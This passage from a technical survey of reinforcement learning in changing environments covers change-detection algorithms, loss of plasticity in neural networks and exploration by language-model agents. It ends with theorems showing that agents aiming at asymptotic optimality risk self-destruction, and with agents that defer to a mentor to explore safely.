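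$$k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})$$

Here $\hat\mu_{1:k}$ is the average of the first $k$ results, $\hat\mu_{k+1:n}$ the average of the rest and $\hat\mu_{1:n}$ the average of them all. For success-or-failure results, the function kl is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when $p = q$ and grows as they move apart. The detector signals a change when the largest value reaches $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta_F)$. A smaller $\delta_F$ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. In the experiments, $\delta_F$ was $1/\sqrt{T}$.

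Suppose the robot probes the high street once in every 100 trips. When the cycle lane opens after 50,000 trips, the robot has 500 results, 300 of them successes. If 38 of the next 40 probes succeed, splitting the results at the opening gives a value of 12.5, below the threshold of 15.2. After 57 successes in 60 probes, the value is 18.3. The detector therefore needs about 50 new probes, which takes 5,000 trips. The delay makes about 750 extra parcels late, and the 500 earlier probes made about 100 extra parcels late. If the robot never detected the change, it would deliver 7,500 extra parcels late over the remaining 50,000 trips.

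DAL doesn't need to know how many changes will occur, because it counts its own restarts. After $k-1$ restarts, with $M$ actions in the covering set, it probes on a share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{kM}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\ln^2 T}$$

of steps. More restarts suggest a more changeable environment, so the share grows. Apart from the logarithms, this is the $\sqrt{N/T}$ rule with the number of restarts in place of $N$.

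Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DAL's regret grows at about the same rate as that of a learner restarted at every true change point. If a learner's regret over $n$ steps is $C\sqrt{n}$, restarting it at each of $N$ changes divides $T$ steps into $N+1$ periods of about $T/(N+1)$ steps, so its total regret is about $C\sqrt{(N+1)T}$. The proof requires every change to noticeably shift at least one monitored average, and the changes to be far enough apart for the detector to collect results before and after each one.

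### How much do the probes contribute?

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on nine kinds of bandit problem, in runs of 50,000 steps with an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes. DAL had the lowest regret in every case, though by a smaller margin when changes were frequent. It also came first or close to first on nine benchmarks built from real data, including news clicks, stock prices and Covid-19 treatments.

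These results are weaker evidence for scheduled probing than they appear. With ten actions in the covering set and a 50,000-step run, the formula makes the first cycle about 166,000 steps long, so after its opening round DAL would schedule no more probes until something triggered a restart. A run would have to last about 35 billion steps before the initial schedule provided 50 probes of each action. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these experiments, and the paper notes that they didn't enforce the required gaps between changes.

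In practice, DAL succeeds with few probes because the version used in experiments with finitely many actions also tests the results of the learner's own choices. Similarly, in the 2024 simulations, detectors that relied entirely on the learner's choices often did better than a similar method with forced exploration. In one set of problems, each change affected a random number of the five actions, so it often affected the preferred action too. In the other, the actions differed so little that the learner had reason to keep trying them all. Neither set closely resembles the robot's problem, where the rejected route improves and the preferred one stays the same.

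A separate experiment used a detector that received only the probes. With linear rewards and 50,000 steps, DAL detected 5.1 of 9.3 changes on average, with a mean delay of 1,624 steps for those it detected. Gerogiannis and colleagues then replaced the fixed order of probes with a bandit rule that favours actions whose histories already contain some evidence of change but still tries every action in the covering set regularly. This raised the number of detected changes to 6.3 and cut the delay to 1,030 steps, but regret hardly changed. In runs of a million steps, the same rule lowered regret by 13 percent.

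DAL also has trouble with fast, continuous drift, which can make the learner's estimates out of date before the detector has enough evidence to trigger a restart. In one comparison, the reward parameters changed randomly at every step. When the changes were small, DAL did better than WeightUCB, which discounts old data, even though WeightUCB was given the true amount of variation in advance. When the changes were larger, WeightUCB did better in two of three kinds of problem.

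### DARLING: detecting changes in an MDP

In an MDP, a change may affect where an action leads as well as its reward. DARLING extends DAL's approach to tasks with episodes of $H$ steps. For each combination of state, action and step within the episode, it keeps a history of rewards. It also keeps a separate history for each possible next state, adding a 1 when the action leads there and a 0 when it doesn't. A change in the transition probabilities then appears as a change in the average of a list of zeros and ones, which the likelihood-ratio test can detect.

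DARLING sets aside whole episodes for probing. In a probing episode, the agent chooses every action at random, and only the detector uses the results. In all other episodes, an ordinary learner chooses the actions. If any history indicates a change, DARLING finishes the episode, resets the learner and erases every history.

For a task with 20 states, two actions and 20 steps per episode, this means 800 reward histories and 16,000 transition histories. A larger task can need far fewer if its rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features, because the agent then has to monitor only $d$ well-chosen state-action pairs at each step. It finds these pairs by acting at random for a period after each restart and keeping the ones it visited most often.

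Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove the first lower bounds for episodic MDPs with abrupt changes. Over $T$ episodes with $N$ changes, every algorithm has regret of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$$

on some MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. In the proof, the agent moves through a tree of choices and ends in either a good or a bad state. One choice leads to the good state slightly more often than the others. In some of the stable periods, an even better choice exists, and the proof places it where the agent is expected to look least often.

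DARLING's regret matches this bound up to logarithmic factors if it uses a suitable learner and its conditions hold. With ten changes in a million episodes, $\sqrt{NT}$ is about 3,200, whereas the $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in the guarantee for scheduled restarts is about 21,500. DARLING's guarantee and the lower bound aren't fully comparable, though, because the lower-bound proof uses changes so small that an agent could barely detect them within a whole stable period, while DARLING's guarantee is for changes that it can detect quickly.

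The guarantee also requires random actions to reach every state often enough. On the 20-position combination lock, about one in 524,000 episodes of random actions reaches the last position. With 50,000 episodes of 20 steps, DARLING would initially schedule one probing episode in about 1,850, so it would test the last position about once in a billion episodes. It would miss a change there unless the change also affected an earlier position. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ avoids this weakness because its bonus makes the agent plan a route to whatever it hasn't tested for a long time.

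DARLING earned the most reward on all ten of its benchmarks, which included a changing combination lock and a version of RiverSwim. Each run had 50,000 episodes, with an average of 659 changes in the hardest setting. Mao and colleagues had tested scheduled restarts with five changes. DARLING also did well under gradual drift, even though almost all the experiments violated the conditions of its guarantee.

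However, we can't tell from total reward how much of the advantage came from detecting changes. If the task has 20 states, two actions and 20 steps, the schedule provides only about 27 probing episodes in a run without restarts. DARLING also uses UCB-MQ, a strong learner for stationary environments, which may account for part of the advantage.

### Why not repair the old plan?

DAL and DARLING erase everything after a change, even when only one street has changed. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) shows that repairing the old plan instead can take almost as much computation as making a new one.

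The smallest possible change to an MDP makes a single action in a single state less likely to lead to one next state and more likely to lead to another. Suppose an algorithm knows exactly what has changed and has to keep its estimate of the best return from the starting state approximately correct. In the worst case, over a long sequence of such changes, each update takes computing time nearly proportional to $SAH$, which is roughly the number of entries in a complete table of action values. Updating the estimate therefore saves little computation over filling in the table again.

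The proof turns a hard search problem into a changing MDP. Each of many actions leads to a random member of a different set, and the updates determine which members give a reward. To keep the best return up to date, the algorithm in effect has to keep checking whether any set contains all the rewarded members. The result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true.

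This result is a limit on computation, not on detection or the number of trials the agent needs. An agent that restarts still has to gather its data again, which may take far more effort than the calculation. The result also describes the worst case, so many real changes may take little computation to handle. For example, closing a street that no good route uses needn't change the plan.

Adding a new action is easier than changing an old one, because a new action can raise the value of a state but never lower it. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per added action grows as $H^5/\epsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in the return. This time doesn't depend on the number of states, but $H^5/\epsilon^3$ is already 3.2 million with 20 steps and an error of 1, so the algorithm saves time only in very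 large environments. They leave open what happens when an agent approximates its values with a function such as a neural network instead of storing them in a table, though they expect a similar limit.

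## Can deep-learning agents adapt to conditions they have not met?

Restarts and change detectors help only if the agent can learn from the new data it then collects. An agent that keeps a table of averages can always do this, because each new result moves an average by a known amount, but an agent that uses a neural network sometimes can't.

Suppose the delivery robot drives in snow for the first time. Its engineers can keep training it, so that each trip changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns camera images into actions. This usually takes many trips. Alternatively, the weights can stay fixed while the robot responds to what it has just observed, for example by braking earlier at a junction after sliding at the previous one. This can work within a single trip, but only if the network has a memory of recent events and its earlier training taught it to use that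 memory.

### Networks that stop learning

*AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers on a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The networks classified up to 88 percent of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

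The same researchers used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction between its feet and the floor every two million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got worse with each new level of friction. When they kept the friction constant, the ant's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Even in a constant environment, a reinforcement learning agent's data change whenever its behaviour does.

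Most of the units in the ant's network had become dormant. A unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. In a common design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input the network receives, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so training can't make the unit active again. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already found that DQN and Rainbow could lose the ability to learn. It reduced the problem by using two units for each sum, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, so that at least one is active unless the sum is exactly zero.

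### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2 contributes 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. If a unit's output drops to zero and stays there, its score falls to 1 percent of its old value after about 460 updates.

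The algorithm occasionally gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does, and protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

On the image tasks, this maintained plasticity throughout the experiment. In the ant experiments, the researchers combined it with L2 regularization, which pulls all weights towards zero, because the results otherwise depended too much on the exact settings. The ant then adapted to each new friction level with little or no loss of plasticity, and with constant friction it kept improving throughout. L2 regularization alone also helped, but it made the weights so small that the ant could not commit to a good way of walking.

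### Why more exploration doesn't help

An exploratory trip changes the robot's later behaviour only if training uses the result to update the network's weights. If the high street gets its cycle lane and the robot tries that route, a network without plasticity will keep undervaluing the street, however many parcels arrive on time.

The image experiments are the clearest evidence for this because they involve no exploration. Every network received the same 1,200 labelled images per task, however badly it was doing, and still failed to learn from them. The ant experiments alone could not have established this because, as Dohare and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning mixes up an agent's ability to learn with its ability to collect informative data. For example, if an ant falls over immediately, most of the data it collects is about falling.

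A loss of plasticity could also misdirect exploration. If RND's predictor network stopped learning, its errors on familiar images would stay large, and the agent would keep returning to places it had already visited many times.

Replacing the network with a fresh one restores the agent's ability to learn but discards everything it knows. Continual backpropagation resets only the parts of the network that the agent is not using, so it is closer to the partial restarts that Nonaka and colleagues tested for Q-learning.

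### Does the problem affect large models?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

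Learning other languages first helped models learn Vietnamese, but further training made them worse at it. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters began to decline right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million began to decline only after the seventh, when it had trained on about 280 billion tokens. Even the largest, with 314 million, eventually declined. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the delay. Models also lost plasticity when the researchers kept the mix of languages constant.

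The measured changes were small. The largest model's improvement on Vietnamese peaked at a little over 1.5 percent, and models in use today are far larger than any in the experiment. The results are a reason to expect the problem in very long training runs, but they are weak evidence that it limits current models.

Some of the earlier experiments may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks can keep their plasticity when the environment changes gradually, and that blending one task into the next reduces the loss when the change would otherwise be abrupt. Abrupt change doesn't explain the ant's loss of plasticity under constant friction, though, and the cause is still uncertain. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found a warning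 sign at the start of a new task: the error surface has lost most of its useful curvature, and gradient-based training makes little progress. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several other symptoms, including dormant units and growing weights, but found none that reliably diagnoses the problem.

### Training an agent to investigate

An agent with fixed weights can still learn during a run if its network has a memory. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained such agents in *RL²*. Their network receives the current observation along with its previous action and reward, and it keeps its memory between episodes in the same environment. After several episodes, the agent starts in a new environment with its memory cleared. Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes in each environment.

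This makes exploration worthwhile. Suppose each training town has two routes, one always on time and the other always late, and the robot makes ten trips in each town. The on-time route is chosen at random for each town. A robot that always turns left delivers an average of five parcels on time per town. A robot that turns left first and switches routes if the parcel is late averages 9.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the second policy without any exploration bonus, because testing a route earns more reward on later trips. If training counted only the first trip in each town, both policies would average 0.5, and training would not reward the robot for learning from the result.

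On the bandit problems and small MDPs in the original experiments, the trained agent performed nearly as well as algorithms people had designed for those problems. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent team (2023) then applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, trained on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world, where the rules for combining objects differed from task to task. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. On new tasks, AdA tried combinations, worked out the rules and used them, often within a few minutes and about as fast as human players.

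How such an agent explores depends on the tasks it was trained on. If no route ever changes during a robot's ten trips in training, the robot learns to stop testing alternatives as soon as one parcel arrives on time. In a town where the other route later improves, it will miss the improvement, as the greedy robot does.

### Language models in unfamiliar environments

Language models can adapt in a similar way, since the results of earlier actions stay in the text they read before choosing the next one, but early tests were discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems described in words. Many runs ended in the greedy trap, where the model never chose the best action again after some early point. In other setups, the model spread its choices almost evenly and never settled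 on one action. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a summary of past results prepared by an outside program.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested exploration in text-based environments, including simulated households and a crafting game. They listed the places, objects and possible interactions that a good explorer should discover in each one. An agent then had up to 100 steps to look around without a task. Afterwards, a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with the help of the explorer's notes. These are averages over three environments:

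| Explorer | Share of the list discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 percent | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6 percent | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 percent | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8 percent | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 percent | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 percent | +8.6 points |

Training the small models to complete tasks made them explore less. Poor exploration was worse than none, because incomplete notes misled the model that used them. However, lower coverage did not always make the notes worse, since Qwen3-4B discovered less after task training but its notes did less damage.

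Ye and colleagues then trained the small models on a mixture of tasks and free exploration, rewarding exploration by the share of the list discovered. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 73.9 percent after training on tasks alone and 77.2 percent after the mixed training. When the model could explore before attempting a task, its success rate rose to 79.5 percent with mixed training but fell slightly to 73.5 percent with task-only training.

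More than half of the gain therefore came without a separate exploration phase. An analysis of failed attempts suggests why. The task-only agent repeated 63 percent of its actions and never recovered from an error, whereas the agent with mixed training repeated 25 percent of its actions and recovered from 20 percent of its errors. The method requires somebody to list what there is to discover in the training environments, but the agent doesn't need such a list after training.

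### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals are not stated. The player has to act to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human standard, which for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

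Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2 percent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent, according to ARC Prize's results page.

Part of the rise came from better memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could also keep its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed. No leading model had got past the first level of that game in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol's weights were the same, but it no longer lost what it had found out.

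The scores below are percentages. Most come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The second score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

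With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With notes only, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved. When Astra could also write and run code, it built models of the games and wrote search programs to plan its moves. In a maze with guards, one of its programs compared predictions with observations, which let Astra detect errors in its model.

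A much smaller system can do well with a good procedure. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests guesses about each game's rules with short batches of actions and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard without a learned exploration policy or any training on the test games.

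The current scores are strong evidence that language models can explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently with fixed weights. But the games are deterministic and have definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. As with the combination lock, one press shows what a button does in a given situation, so the test provides little evidence of how models would handle events that occur by chance once in 10,000 trips.

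### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its working context, so it could carry knowledge forward only in its files.

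The agents climbed, built towers, drew patterns with the cubes and ran experiments. Cloos and colleagues then gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had the same model and instructions but no notes from the island.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest rock, the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
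| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar scores | similar scores |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to throw the rock hard enough to produce extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Without its notes on this technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire.

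Mistakes also persisted in the files. One agent had wrongly written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. Its tallest-tower score rose after the researchers deleted the claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and did not get onto one in 30 hours or in the tests that followed. These agents were in the same position as the robot that gave up on the canal path after one late parcel. Retrying can correct such mistakes. One agent had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a different height, succeeded, and later used the rock to climb the Spire.

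The study shows only that free exploration beats no experience. It had no group that spent the 30 hours practising set tasks, so it can't show whether free exploration is the better use of the time. Mistakes on the island were also unusually easy to undo, because an agent that threw the ring into the ocean got it back at the next hourly reset.

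## Does thorough exploration end in disaster when mistakes are permanent?

The answer is close to yes for agents that aim to perform optimally in every possible environment. Cohen and colleagues prove, under one assumption about the environment, that such an agent will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to. Agents with more modest goals can avoid this, usually with someone's help.

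### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

The hourly reset on the simulated islands undid every mistake the agents made. Most guarantees for exploration also assume that mistakes can be undone. UCBVI restarts after each episode, and UCRL2's regret bound requires a finite diameter. The older paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that one policy can learn to act optimally in a whole class of MDPs if they are ergodic. An environment is ergodic if some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake.

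Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any useful extent. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives the example of a machine that drives down a steep slope and can't climb back up.

Some algorithms drop only part of the assumption. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) deals with states that the agent can never reach. Optimistic planners keep searching for these states and suffer linear regret, whereas the paper's algorithm, TUCRL, learns to stop searching. But TUCRL still assumes that the agent can return to its starting point from any state it can reach, which excludes environments with traps.

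### A fork with a trap

An example with three states shows why some such assumption is necessary. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose the delivery robot starts at a fork with two ramps that look the same. One leads to a street where it earns a reward of 1 at every step. The other leads into the canal, where it earns nothing. The robot cannot return from either.

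A second town is identical except that the ramps are swapped. The robot has no information that distinguishes the towns, so it takes the left ramp with the same probability, $q$, in both. It ends up in the canal with probability $q$ in one town and $1-q$ in the other, so the risk is 50 percent or more in at least one of them.

Giving the robot a safe alternative doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it can also stay at the fork and earn 0.5 per step. If there is any chance it takes a ramp, it risks the canal in one of the two towns. To be certain of avoiding the canal in both, it must stay at the fork forever. Over 1,000 steps it then earns 500, while the better ramp would earn it nearly 1,000. No learner without prior knowledge can both find the better ramp and be sure of avoiding the canal.

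Prior knowledge helps only if it is the right kind. Yu and Heidt's algorithm is given the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. It divides the environment into regions in which the agent can move about freely, learns the best policy for each, and computes which region the agent should settle in. The algorithm converges to the best long-run average reward. At the fork, however, the information it is given shows only that both ramps are one-way. To learn which is better, the algorithm needs data from both, and Yu and Heidt note that one continuous run may not provide it. Someone would have to simulate the canal or send a second robot into it to get the missing data.

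Another approach is to judge an agent only on how well it does from the state it has ended up in. E3's guarantee works this way when later rewards count for less. A robot at the bottom of the canal can still meet this standard, because the mistake that put it there isn't counted.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Asymptotic optimality uses this lenient standard. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ be the best value any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

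$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which still allows occasional bursts of poor performance. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Computable environments include ones that change over time and never return to the same state. Thompson sampling over all computable environments is weakly optimal. An agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, is strongly optimal with ordinary discounting.

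The theorem rests on the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it never reaches a point after which it gets nearly the maximum all the time.

The theorem also uses a definition of opportunity. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring and, each time, following the same plan for the same number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. For the robot, the situation might be arriving at the canal bridge, and the plan turning left and driving for three steps. If no such situation and plan exist, the event has become inaccessible.

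Cohen and his co-authors prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment without a heaven, with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. For example, a robot locked in a garage can't fall into the canal, but it also can't deliver parcels.

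Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Low regret requires an agent to do nearly as well as it could have done from the beginning. The theorem shows that the danger remains even if past mistakes don't count against the agent.

### Why such an agent has to try everything

The proof depends on a lemma that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

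Suppose the robot has driven off the bridge exactly four times, has somehow survived, and never does it again. A second world could be identical to the real one until the robot drives off a fifth time, and then give the maximum reward forever. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart from what it has observed. In the second world, the best possible value at the bridge is 1, because the robot could drive off and collect the maximum reward from then on. But it never does, and by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1, so the gap between the two values never closes. Because the second world is computable, this contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the robot must drive off a fifth time. The same argument applies to the sixth time and every later one.

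For a plan with several steps, the proof extends the argument one step at a time. If each attempt destroys the robot with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $m$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Since the number of attempts has no limit, the chance of surviving them all is zero.

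The robot has to keep repeating its attempts because the environment might change. In a stationary MDP, it could stop once it had enough data about the bridge. But if the environment may change in any computable way, the next attempt might always turn out differently, so no amount of data is enough. An agent in a changing town has to keep probing rejected routes for the same reason.

### How far the theorem reaches

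The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no probability of disaster by any particular time. An agent could stay away from the canal for its first billion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. An agent can also try something infinitely often but very rarely. If the robot drives off the bridge only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a 1 percent risk each time, its total risk over the first million steps is about 6 percent. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any finite training run will end in disaster, or that a short run is safe.

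The result also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. If a robot's designers exclude worlds in which driving off a bridge leads to endless reward, the robot never has to test that possibility, but its guarantee no longer covers those worlds. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, accepting a small chance of missing out on something wonderful.

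An agent can also choose to stop exploring by weighing probabilities, without ruling out any possibility. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always pays 0.5, and action 1 pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50 percent belief that action 1 will never pay and a 25 percent belief that it pays from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If action 1 still pays nothing at step 100, the agent's belief that it will never pay rises to 99 percent, and one more trial is worth at most 0.46, so the agent rationally stops exploring. If action 1 starts to pay at step 10,000, the agent will never find out, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

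Cohen and his co-authors also acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with true incapacitation. A fence along the canal, for example, makes falling in inaccessible and may leave the robot just as capable as before. But the theorem covers every event, so the designers would need to prevent every serious accident in some such way, including those they haven't thought of.

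Designers who want a learner to survive in a dangerous and largely unknown environment should not make asymptotic optimality its goal. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising a child, where "breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not" and parents try to keep the child's surroundings nearly ergodic.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

They propose the weaker goal of doing at least as well as a mentor, who could be a person or an existing program that people trust. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs, or lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

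Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Let $I_{m,k}$ be the information that it expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. At every step, Mentee behaves as if it draws a length $m$ with probability $1/(m(m+1))$, which favors short lengths, and then draws $k$ uniformly from the whole numbers below $m$. It then defers with probability $\eta I_{m,k}/m$, capped at 1, where the constant $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. Because $k$ can be above zero, recent expectations as well as current ones affect whether Mentee defers. This gives the mentor a real chance of acting for all $m$ steps when Mentee expects them to be informative.

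Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Mentee begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep deferring with substantial probability, because that would give it an infinite amount of information. In the limit, Mentee also gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, because it eventually predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly. If that policy were better than its own, Mentee would predict that and change its behaviour.

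Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, some with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever and others with dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. Only Mentee had access to somebody who knew where the traps were, so the comparison shows the value of good advice more than the merits of its rule for seeking it.

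Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts. Despite its guarantee, though, it may generalise badly and enter a trap while doing what it wrongly expects to be best.

### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, close much of this gap. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its beliefs. It then chooses the policy

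$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept. In other words, it picks the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose the robot can cross the frozen canal or take the road, which has a value of 0.7. It gives 94 percent probability to a model in which the ice holds and crossing has a value of 0.9, and 4 percent to one in which the ice breaks and crossing has a value of 0. An agent that maximises the average value crosses. So does a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.9$, because the first model alone covers 90 percent of the probability. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent has to keep both models, and it takes the road because crossing is worth 0 in the second.

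A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so this one also needs a mentor. It samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, much as in Thompson sampling, and calculates how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if this estimate exceeds the agent's own best worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

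The additional guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

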